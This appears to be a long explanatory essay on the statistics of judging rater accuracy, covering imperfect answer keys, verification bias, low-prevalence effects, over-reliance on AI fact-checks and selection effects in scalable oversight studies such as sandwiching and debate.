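When the crowd and the experts both judge every item, independent errors in the answer key shrink the experts' lead but can't reverse it. The experts can misleadingly score below the crowd when a router sends them the hard items, and the same answer key then widens that gap by almost five points.

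An analyst who knows e can reverse the formula:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general version of the correction, for human checkers who wrongly accept and wrongly reject answers at different rates. But the error rate used has to match the items being corrected. The key in the example is wrong on 4.6% of all items. If the analyst uses that average for both groups, the "corrected" gap is −13.1, which is worse than with no correction. The analyst would have to correct easy and hard items separately, which requires a good measure of difficulty.

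Researchers have found much higher error rates in some expert-written tests than in these examples. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI models. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, so fewer answers were wrong than these figures might suggest. On items where the question or answer had been wrong, AI models scored 30 to 40 points higher after the revision.

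Hard physics tests have similar problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields. After they corrected or removed faulty material, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Some faults were in the grading rather than the key. For example, one automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key expressed the same quantity as (√6/18)P.

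The audit kept 82 of 100 questions from an undergraduate test but only 116 of 202 from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. This fits the idea that answer keys are worse on hard questions, though the reviewers checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and it failed more of the hard ones.

### Mistakes that experts and the key share

Experts in a field learn from the same textbooks and guidelines, so they often make the same mistakes. If an outdated guideline misleads both the expert who wrote the key and the expert who judges the item, the expert judge gets credit for a wrong answer, and a crowd rater who answers correctly loses a point.

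Let c be the share of items on which both the rater and the key are wrong. For yes-or-no questions,

measured accuracy = a − e + 2c.

For the 90% expert and the key with 15% errors, the result depends entirely on c.

| Items on which both are wrong | Expert's measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 1.5% (independent errors) | 78% |
| 7.5% | 90% |
| 10% (the key repeats every expert error) | 95% |

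The score is too high whenever the rater shares more than half of the key's errors. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) likewise reports that independent errors usually make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a correlation of 0.4 raised a test's apparent sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, from 80% to 96%.

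AI raters have this problem too. *False Confidence* (2026) scored a model that outlines neck bones on X-rays against two answer keys for the same 76 images. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, the model scored 0.897 against expert labels and 0.973 against the output of a related model. Both models had learned partly from the same expert labels, so they tended to make the same errors.

Knowing the key's error rate doesn't solve this. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several corrections that use a known error rate, and all performed poorly when the errors were correlated. On flagged items, a bad key lowers the experts' scores, while mistakes they share with the key raise them, and we can't tell from the scores alone which effect is larger.

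### Answers checked only after escalation

Many companies verify an answer only if someone has escalated the item. This can badly distort a crowd's score. Suppose crowd raters judge 1,000 items and get 880 right, and colleagues escalate half of the wrong judgments and a tenth of the right ones. Experts then check 60 wrong judgments and 88 right ones, so the crowd appears to be 59% accurate when it is actually 88% accurate.

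Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, because doctors tend to give the definitive test to patients whose first test looked abnormal. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients, a scan and a biopsy.

| | Biopsy finds disease | Biopsy finds none | No biopsy | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
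| Abnormal scan | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan was abnormal for 50 of the 55 with the disease, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal for 35 of the 60 without it, a *specificity* of 58%.

The *Begg–Greenes correction* assumes that patients with the same scan result are equally likely to have the disease whether or not they had a biopsy. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found disease, so about 66.7 of all 100 such patients should have it. One in eight of the biopsies after a normal scan found disease, so 50 of those 400 patients should have it. The corrected figures are

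sensitivity = 66.7 / (66.7 + 50) = 57%

specificity = 350 / (350 + 33.3) = 91%.

The scan misses many sick patients but rarely raises a false alarm, the opposite of what the results among biopsied patients suggested. If the scan were an AI rater that flags faulty outputs and the biopsy were expert review, the company would think it catches 91% of faulty outputs when it catches 57%.

Like the estimates for skipped items, the correction needs data that are missing at random and some overlap. If users' complaints had prompted those 40 reviews, it would probably exaggerate how many faults the AI rater missed, and it can't be calculated if experts review no unflagged outputs. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) therefore repeats the advice to verify a random share of the negatives. In the prostate cancer study it analyses,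 only one of the 221 men who tested negative on all three screening tests had a biopsy, and doctors chose him because a computer system had detected a lesion.

Even a random share can be too small for a reliable correction. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cases of disease instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, rising to 87% with one case and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers conclude that standard corrections are inadequate when verification reveals few missed cases, which is common in screening and would be common for a good AI rater.

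The physics audit was selective in a similar way. On four of its six tests, reviewers checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so they could find right answers marked wrong but not wrong answers marked right because they matched an error in the key. Removing questions that one model failed also tends to help that model most. On three of those four tests, GPT-5.6-Sol gained more than the two other models in the main comparison, although some of its extra gain may be deserved.

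Another common shortcut is to have a senior expert settle only the items on which raters disagree. Goldfarb and colleagues describe using this shortcut to build the expert-labelled sets that calibrate their AI judges. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say that medical researchers typically advise against a similar method, *discrepancy analysis*, because it gives biased estimates. When two raters make the same mistake, they agree, so the senior expert never checks the item and both raters get credit for a wrong answer.

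This shortcut works better for comparing crowds with experts than its reputation suggests. In the 1,000-item example, both groups are wrong on about 17 items. Settling only the disagreements counts these shared errors as correct, which raises each group's score by 1.7 points and leaves the 6.4-point difference unchanged. But this works only if both groups judged the same items and the senior expert is right. If the senior expert repeats the experts' mistake on half of the 39 disagreements where the crowd is right, the experts' lead grows to 10.3 points.

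It is safer to report the extra check without changing any labels. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a third test on 86 disputed results, which agreed with the new product on 55. The researchers still didn't reclassify any result, because they had retested only the disagreements and the third test had its own limits.

### Crowd and expert labels on MultiPref

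In *Whose Gold?* (August 2026), independent researcher Anik Jha measured how much it matters who writes the answer key. The study uses MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers from six AI models. Two crowd raters and two experts compared each pair on a five-point scale. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field.

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. A group of two has no majority when it splits, so Jha's main analysis included only the 2,885 pairs on which each group was unanimous. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a verdict, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

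Keeping only unanimous pairs is a form of selection that discards 72% of the data. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because the pairs it keeps are probably easier. Across all pairs, however, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how Jha handled splits. The 2.5% figure comes from treating every split as a tie, which can't count as an opposite winner.

Some of the 9.2% may be due to chance rather than expertise. Suppose crowds and experts had identical tastes, and on every pair each rater independently had an 80% chance of choosing the more popular answer. Both groups would be unanimous on 46% of pairs, and on 11% of those they would choose opposite winners. To check this, Jha could regroup each pair's four raters into two teams of one expert and one crowd rater, and count the opposite winners again.

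Crowds and experts disagreed about as often whether the two models were close in quality or far apart. Jha divided the pairs into thirds by the difference in quality between the models, and the groups' verdicts differed on 48.1% of pairs in the closest third, 50.3% in the middle third and 51.4% in the most lopsided third. This is evidence against the idea that crowds and experts differ mainly on close calls, but it is weak because a strong model and a weak one can give equally good answers to an easy question.

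Crowd and expert labels ranked the six models in the same order, but Jha warns against relying much on this agreement. Switching between crowd and expert labels typically moved a model's win rate by about two points, and at least one model changed rank in 28% of simulated repeats. If the models were evenly spaced over the same range, the chance of at least one change would be 86% with ten models and over 99.9% with twenty.

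Jha also tested three AI judges, and all of them agreed more with the crowd than with the experts.

| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

These figures cover only pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict when the answers were swapped. On all the sampled pairs, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two were not clearly distinguishable from zero. Jha suggests that the judges may have picked up the crowd's preferences in training but has not tested this. The experts' verdicts may also be less consistent, which would lower anyone's agreement with them. Either way, a report of how often an AI judge agrees with humans is incomplete unless it says who those humans were.

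### When there is no single right answer

Many disagreements on MultiPref are about something other than errors. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined samples of pairs on which raters disagreed. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements, an unclear prompt to 20% and errors in the answers to only 14%. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and the other 53. If experts prefer the long answer and the crowd prefers the short one, neither group is wrong.

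On this view, such items have no single correct answer, and a gap in "accuracy" reflects only whose taste the researchers used as the standard. That seems right for the necklaces but not for a drug dose, and many AI answers involve both kinds of question. The 14% may also be too low, because the researchers identified the causes themselves and could have misclassified errors that only a specialist would notice as differences in style.

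Questions of fact can lack a clear answer too. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI assistant. The assistant raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the labels in a public database. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the same images and judged 23 indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

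Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 doubtful images, where the assistant had moved students towards the database's labels. The new panel is not necessarily more reliable than the database, since its members often disagreed before they discussed the images. Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the result depends on which expert answer key they use.

Researchers can still measure agreement without a single answer key. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of all items and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.65 between the expert and individual crowd raters and 0.47 among the crowd raters. These results support using the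 crowd's majority as a standard, but they don't show whether the expert or the majority was right on the 14 items where they differed.

Researchers can also test factual judgment separately, using errors they planted themselves, so that neither the crowd nor the experts write the answer key. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write both correct and deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, then checked them by hand. Crowd raters and a group with master's degrees compared the answers in pairs. The two groups barely agreed (kappa = 0.08).

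The planted errors show that the raters with master's degrees were better than the crowd at telling correct answers from badly wrong ones. Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The crowd rated correct answers 66 points above answers of similar length with several major factual errors, a win rate of about 59%. For the raters with master's degrees, the difference was 270 points, a win rate of about 83%. These raters compared only 200 of the 5,280 possible pairs, though, and were not specialists in the questions' subjects.

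## How being sent the hard items changes the raters

The calculations so far assume that an item's outcomes don't depend on where the other items go, which statisticians call *no interference*. Under this assumption, the experts in the 1,000-item example get 80% of hard items right whether they judge 48 of them or 200.

Let z1 to zn record which group judges each of n items. In principle, whether item i gets a correct judgment could depend on the whole list, and for 1,000 items and two groups there are 2^1000 possible lists. No interference reduces them to the two potential outcomes, Y(expert) and Y(crowd), because only the item's own assignment counts:

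Yi(z1, …, zn) = Yi(zi)

A router changes a rater's whole queue at once, so it is hard to believe that experts or crowd raters will judge a given item the same way they did before. Experts who used to judge a random mix now see mostly hard items, many of them faulty, and they usually know why they were sent them. Crowd raters now see long runs of sound outputs.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

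In a 2005 visual search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*, and smaller drops in the share of displays with a target also produce it. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the hit rate, corrected for false alarms, fell from 58% to 40% when that share fell from 50% to 10%.

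How often the target appears can affect experts' judgments too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of the cases in that work had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate on healthy cases was also higher in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy on the 100 cases was 75% in the clinic and about 80% in the laboratory. Prevalence may not explain the whole change, because the settings also differed in that no patient's care depended on the laboratory readings.

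*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changes. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The average shift was large, but small studies tended to report the most extreme results, which suggests that publication bias has inflated it. Some studies don't find the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses at low prevalence, perhaps because its task was easy.

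For raters of AI outputs, the shift could go the other way, because deciding whether an answer is misleading is closer to sorting things into categories than to searching a picture. In some sorting experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people who got no feedback widened a category as its members became rare. A crowd rater who seldom sees a faulty answer and gets no feedback might therefore start to count borderline answers as faulty. When the experimenters gave feedback after every item, people became more reluctant to report rare cases, as in visual search.

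### Equal skill, unequal scores

A shift in threshold can create an apparent difference in skill where none exists. Signal detection theory, which Caruso and colleagues use to separate the two, treats a rater's impression of each item as a number. Suppose that sound items give impressions averaging 0 and faulty items give impressions averaging 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the rater calls an item faulty if the number exceeds a threshold. If p is the share of faulty items in the queue, the threshold that gives the most correct judgments is

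1 + ln((1 − p) / p) / 2.

Suppose a company's experts and crowd raters are equally skilled, and each group uses the best threshold for its own queue. A router sends the experts 200 items, half of them faulty, and the crowd 800 items, 5% of them faulty. The experts' threshold is then 1 and the crowd's is about 2.5.

| | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items called faulty | 84% | 32% |
| Sound items called sound | 84% | 99% |
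| Raw accuracy | 84% | 96% |
| Accuracy reweighted to the experts' mix (50% faulty) | 84% | 66% |
| Accuracy reweighted to the mix of all items (14% faulty) | 84% | 90% |

The analyst here knows exactly which items are faulty, so conditions for reweighting are about as favourable as they get. Reweighting still makes the experts look 18 points better on one mix and 6 points worse on the other, even though the two groups are equally good. It changes how much each item counts, but it can't change the threshold the rater used to judge it.

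In this example, the analyst could find that the two groups are equally skilled by estimating sensitivity instead of accuracy. To do this, the analyst converts the share of faulty items caught and the share of sound items wrongly flagged into standard-deviation units, then subtracts the second from the first. The result is 2 for both groups. This calculation relies on the bell-shaped impressions assumed above, and the estimate would be rough with only 40 faulty items in the crowd's queue. It also can't correct for changes in attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, and an inattentive rater may really be worse at the task temporarily.

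### When raters know that the AI was unsure

A rater who receives flagged items often knows that an AI system has already tried them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether this knowledge affects accuracy. They asked 198 people on Prolific to decide whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, but the researchers varied what they told participants about each one. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that participants who saw this message assumed the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not test this.

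Showing the AI's prediction had the opposite effect, lowering average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Compared with no message, seeing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others.

The size of that harm depends on how the researchers chose the photographs. They balanced the set so that the AI was right on exactly half, which makes the average loss 1.8 points. Among all the images the system would have deferred, the AI was right on 57.7%. At that rate, the same two effects would give a loss of about 0.7 points. So even when a test uses only deferred items, its results can differ from what would happen in the real queue.

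Bondi and colleagues don't expect the pattern to hold for every dataset or level of expertise. The deferral message also helped the two wildlife experts who took the survey, though their results differed in other ways. Whether the message helps or hurts, it creates a measurement problem. If a company tests experts on items that aren't marked as deferred, then sends them items they know the AI deferred, the test measured a different Y(expert) from the one the company needs.

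### Time and effort

Hard items take longer, so a rater with a queue of them must either judge fewer items or hurry. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) recorded how long people took to check statements drawn from Wikipedia when shown an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the probability at 50%. Easy statements in a mixed queue give raters a rest, which they lose when a router keeps those statements for the AI.

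It is unclear how much this tires people. Participants in the same experiments worked faster as they went through 30 or 40 statements, with no clear loss of accuracy. But the median session in the first experiment lasted 44 minutes, so this is weak evidence about how tired an expert gets when judging hard cases all day.

The Gemini fact-checking study shows how easily a slower pace could be misattributed to harder items. Raters judged about 25 sentences an hour in the first round, which included all kinds of sentences, and about 14 an hour in the second, which included only sentences on which the AI was less confident. The pace was still only 13 an hour in a third round, which used the full range of sentences again. Most raters in the later rounds also had material from an AI assistant to read, which took time.

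Jain and colleagues also tested whether money would help by offering some unassisted raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. These raters were 68.9% accurate on the 280 flagged sentences, compared with 67.3% for those not offered the bonus, a difference that could easily be chance.

### AI assistance on flagged sentences

In the second round, Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, each with its own group of about 72 raters. One group worked without help. The others saw different parts of the AI's fact-check, which could include its search results, selected quotations from web pages, its reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. One group saw a "debate" in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and inaccurate.

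Search results with selected quotations, shown without reasoning or a verdict, were the only kind of help that clearly raised accuracy on the flagged sentences. The table compares this help with no help and with a fuller version of the fact-check. The last figure can be derived from the others.

| What raters saw | All flagged sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
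| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning followed them too readily, a problem called *over-reliance*. They did very well when the AI was right and worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing only the overall verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. The debate did not, but raters who saw it scored 64.9%, which was not reliably different from the score of unassisted raters.

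Raters do well to follow the AI's verdict on items where it is nearly always right, but the router removes most of those items. A company that chose its assistant by testing it on all sentences could therefore pick one that does harm on the sentences left for people to judge.

To get enough votes for a majority on each sentence, the researchers repeated the quotations condition with 264 raters. The majority was right on 84.5% of flagged sentences, which brought the whole scheme's accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when raters had no help.

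### The benefit disappeared with practice

That two-point gain may come as much from practice as from the quotations. The 89.3% came from the first round, and the repeat was open to everyone who had taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that experience could have contributed. In the third round, when raters had still more practice, the scheme reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations. Showing raters everything, including verdicts and confidence, now lowered their individual accuracy on the flagged sentences to 70.0%, compared with 74.1% for unassisted raters.

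Unassisted accuracy on those sentences rose by almost seven points from 67.3% in the second round. Some of this rise may be interference, because the second-round raters worked through a queue of low-confidence sentences, while the third-round raters saw the same sentences scattered among easier ones. Practice probably explains most of the rise, because accuracy on the full set, where the mix was the same both times, rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the third.

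If the company routes all the hard items to experts, the experts keep improving on them while the crowd gets no practice. A year later, the crowd's old score on hard items may be too high and the experts' too low, even if both were correct when the company measured them.

### Predicting accuracy in a routed queue

Agarwal and colleagues have some of the best evidence that interference can be small. Instead of assuming no interference, they made the weaker assumption that a person's accuracy depends only on the stated probability that a statement is true. Other items in the queue can then affect accuracy, but only by changing that probability. They estimated the relationship from 1,501 people who saw the AI's exact probability for every statement, then used it to predict how 2,000 new people would do under other arrangements.

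In one arrangement, the AI decided the statements it was fairly sure about, and people judged the rest, which the AI had given probabilities of being true from about 0.40 to 0.67. These people were told only that 57% of their statements were true. Their predicted accuracy was 64%, and the results matched it. People who judged the full mix without AI help also got 64% of these same statements right, so in this case accuracy on them in a mixed set would have predicted accuracy in the queue.

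The test was mild because the share of true statements fell only from 65% to 57%, and each person judged eight statements under each arrangement, too few for boredom or fatigue to build up. Accuracy rose when the stated probability changed more. On statements that the AI thought were probably false, people were right 61% of the time when they knew only the overall share of true statements, but 73% of the time when told that about 24% of statements like these were true.

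Agarwal and colleagues also consider a case they did not test, in which the AI approves every statement it considers more than 58% likely to be true and people judge the rest. Based on scores from the mixed set, people would be right on 61.2% of the statements they judge. If people adjust to a queue with fewer true statements, the prediction rises to 65.3%. Reweighting the mixed-set scores, even perfectly, would still give 61.2%.

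A company that wants to know how well experts judge flagged items therefore has to test the experts in a flagged queue, with the usual share of faults, the usual messages and the usual workload, or run a trial of the whole scheme. If it adds test items, they should be few enough that the queue doesn't change much. Evans and colleagues added 100 mammograms to radiologists' normal work, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing the added cases.

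## Selection inside scalable oversight experiments

In scalable oversight experiments, the researchers decide who judges what, so no router sends hard items to experts. Selection still occurs when researchers choose which participants, questions and sessions to count. They usually have good reasons, but some of these choices change what the results mean.

### The sandwiching design

A test of scalable oversight needs a task that non-experts can't judge reliably alone, but someone must know the right answers to score the result. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to meet both requirements, called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than non-experts, who stand in for crowd raters, but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or from anything experts have written. The experts only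 score the result at the end.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified form of the idea at Anthropic. Participants could chat with a fixed model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions largely from practice exams for students and professionals. The other used QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

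Each participant answered 100 randomly chosen questions with the model's help and then a different random 100 without it, so neither set was harder except by chance. Any benefit from practice would have favoured the unaided answers, which came second.

The expert baseline in this sandwiching experiment is weaker, because no experts answered the experiment's own questions. For MMLU, the "expert" score of 90% is what the test's creators assumed a committee of experts would get. For QuALITY, the 93.5% comes from earlier readers who had no time limit, so an "expert" on that task is anyone with enough time to read the story.

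### Leaving out the best participants

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one person per task from their reported results. Without the model, the excluded participant scored 84% on MMLU, while the other four averaged 57%. On QuALITY, the excluded participant scored 89% and the others averaged 49%. Both also beat the model's best score. The researchers excluded them because sandwiching assumes that participants lack some knowledge or skill that the model can supply. They couldn't fully rule out cheating, but based on their other dealings with the two, they judged that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

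Leaving out the two participants lowers the unaided baseline by 5.4 points on MMLU and 8.1 on QuALITY. It also raises the average benefit of using the model, because somebody who already scores 89% can gain at most 11 points. The published results don't include the two participants' scores with the model, but we can work out a range for them.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, four participants | 57.2% | 48.6% |
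| Unaided, all five | 62.6% | 56.7% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| With the model, four participants | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Average gain, four participants | 18.2 | 28.2 |
| Average gain, all five, if the fifth reached 100% | 17.8 | 24.8 |
| Average gain, all five, if the fifth gained nothing | 14.6 | 22.6 |

The main finding, that people gained a lot from using the model, still holds unless the model made the two strong participants perform much worse. Bowman and colleagues call excluding those two "a real but unavoidable selection effect" and warn that it makes it harder to notice people whom the model doesn't help.

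The exclusion is easy to defend in a test of whether people who know less than a model can supervise it, but harder to defend when a company is deciding whether to give its crowd raters an AI assistant. Two of the ten people recruited hardly needed an assistant, and a company that recruited the same way would probably hire some people like them.

Luck can't explain the two's leads of 27 and 40 points, because the chance error in a score from 100 questions is about five points. Leaving out someone who was merely lucky would have been a different mistake. Researchers are more likely to make that mistake when they select questions, because each question usually gets only a few answers.

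### Questions that non-experts get wrong

QuALITY also has a harder subset, QuALITY-HARD, which contains the questions that most of five readers got wrong when given 45 seconds with the story. Readers with unlimited time got 89% of these questions right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used this subset but kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. They also dropped questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, since a single quotation might settle those.

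The unanimity rule is stricter when more people answer. Of the questions in the study, 59% had three unhurried readers and the rest had five. If each reader has an 80% chance of being right, three will all be right 51% of the time and five only 33%. Questions with fewer readers are therefore more likely to pass by luck.

GPQA Diamond uses a similar filter for scientific knowledge. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was made from GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% of the full set correctly. Skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, despite spending over half an hour per question on average with free use of the web. Diamond consists of the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts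 answered incorrectly.

### What the filter does to the gap

An invented example shows how such a filter affects scores. Suppose experts have a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, while non-experts have a 50% chance on half and a 20% chance on the rest. A question that is easy for experts is no more likely than any other to be easy for non-experts. Over all the questions, experts average 65% and non-experts 35%.

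The researchers show each question to two experts and three non-experts. They keep a question if both experts are right and at least two non-experts are wrong.

- Both experts are right on 0.9² = 81% of the questions that are easy for experts and 0.4² = 16% of the others.
- At least two non-experts are wrong on 50% of the questions where each has an even chance, and on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 90% of the others.

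About 34% of the questions pass. The researchers can then score the groups on the answers they already have, or recruit new raters to answer the same questions.

| | Experts | Non-experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Kept questions, fresh raters | 82% | 31% | 51 |
| Kept questions, the answers used for filtering | 100% | 18% | 82 |

The gap grows from 30 points to 51 because the filter changes the mix of questions. Questions that are easy for experts make up 84% of those kept, up from half of the original set, and questions that are very hard for non-experts make up 64%, also up from half. Any new group of similar raters would also show this part of the increase on the kept questions.

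The other 31 points come from using the same answers twice, first to choose the questions and then to score the raters. Some questions passed because an expert guessed well or a non-expert made a careless mistake. New raters won't have the same luck on those questions, so their scores will be closer to what their skill would predict, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

Filtering questions by raters' answers can greatly widen the measured gap between experts and non-experts through luck alone. Suppose every question is equally hard, with experts always having a 65% chance of being right and non-experts 35%. The gap would be 79 points on the answers used for filtering, but fresh raters would still differ by the original 30.

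Reusing answers does the most harm in a test of an AI assistant. Fresh non-experts given an assistant that has no effect will score 31%, so if researchers use 18% as the unaided baseline, the assistant will appear to have added 13 points. Using the experts' 100% as the target will also overstate the gap between assisted non-experts and experts by 18 points.

### Fresh answers to filtered questions

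The QuALITY figures show both effects on real questions. Unhurried readers scored 89% on QuALITY-HARD and, by construction, 100% on the questions that Michael and colleagues kept. The researchers knew that 100% was too high a ceiling, so they asked the debaters, who had read the stories, to rate whether each official answer was correct, and used the ratings to estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%. On that estimate, the stricter filter raised the attainable score by 3.5 points, and reusing the answers added the other 7.5. The split is rough because rating an answer is different from finding it, and debaters may have been able to guess the intended answer even when they thought it was wrong.

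OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes recruiting new experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions, so that it could compare them with its o1 model. It reports that o1, whose highest score was 78.0%, did better than the experts. The new experts therefore scored below 78% on questions that the original pair had, by definition, answered perfectly. Regression to the mean may not explain the whole drop of more than 22 points, because the new experts may have differed from the original ones in skill or effort.

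### The case for filtering

The argument for these filters is that a test of oversight needs questions that non-experts can't judge alone. If people already get 95% of the questions right, even a perfect assistant can add only five percentage points, and a study would need thousands of answers to tell a good assistant from a mediocre one. Future AI systems are also likely to produce work that people can't check unaided, so questions that are too hard for non-experts are closer to the problem researchers care about.

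Requiring experts to match the answer key also helps, since it removes many of the questions whose key is wrong, though it can't remove all of them. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of correct and deliberately flawed solutions, cites an estimate that between 74% and 100% of the answers in GPQA Diamond are correct, and it leaves out further questions that its own experts considered wrong or undecidable. A question that tricks people can also look like one with a wrong key. Land and Bikel flagged six of 165 Diamond questions on which weaker AI models answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on an answer that the key marks wrong. They treat the key as correct because non-experts can't reliably settle questions this specialised, and they note that the wrong options were designed to draw non-experts into this pattern.

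I find the defence convincing for comparing two oversight methods on the same filtered questions, provided that new people answer under both methods. But it doesn't justify quoting the gap on those questions as the general difference between experts and crowds. In the invented example, the gap is 51 points on the filtered questions, which are about a third of the total, and 30 points on the full set.

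Researchers can also make a task hard without selecting questions by how people answered them. Bowman and colleagues did this with a time limit. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, who then had little basis for choosing an answer. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. So although the study's questions were filtered, its judges' baseline did not depend on the hurried readers' mistakes.

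### Stopping, timing and confidence in the 2023 debates

Michael and colleagues tested whether people can find the truth by listening to experts who may be lying. In a debate, two people who had read a story argued before a judge for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the judge questioned a single reader, who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

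Judges decided when to end each debate or consultancy. They lost a little of their score for every extra round, so a judge who was 90% sure would gain by continuing only if another round was likely to raise that to about 92%. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies 4.0.

This difference in length doesn't bias the 10-point comparison. Every session ended with a verdict that counted, and the stopping rule was the same in both conditions. If debate lets judges decide sooner, that is part of its effect. But the result may not hold in a system that fixes the number of rounds or penalizes judges more for taking longer.

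Short debates can't be fairly compared with long ones, because judges probably stop early when the answer seems obvious. The researchers report that a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts came after only one round, and they suggest making judges wait longer. That may be good advice, but the figure doesn't establish it, because if a quarter of the correct verdicts also came after one round, stopping early would be no more common among mistakes.

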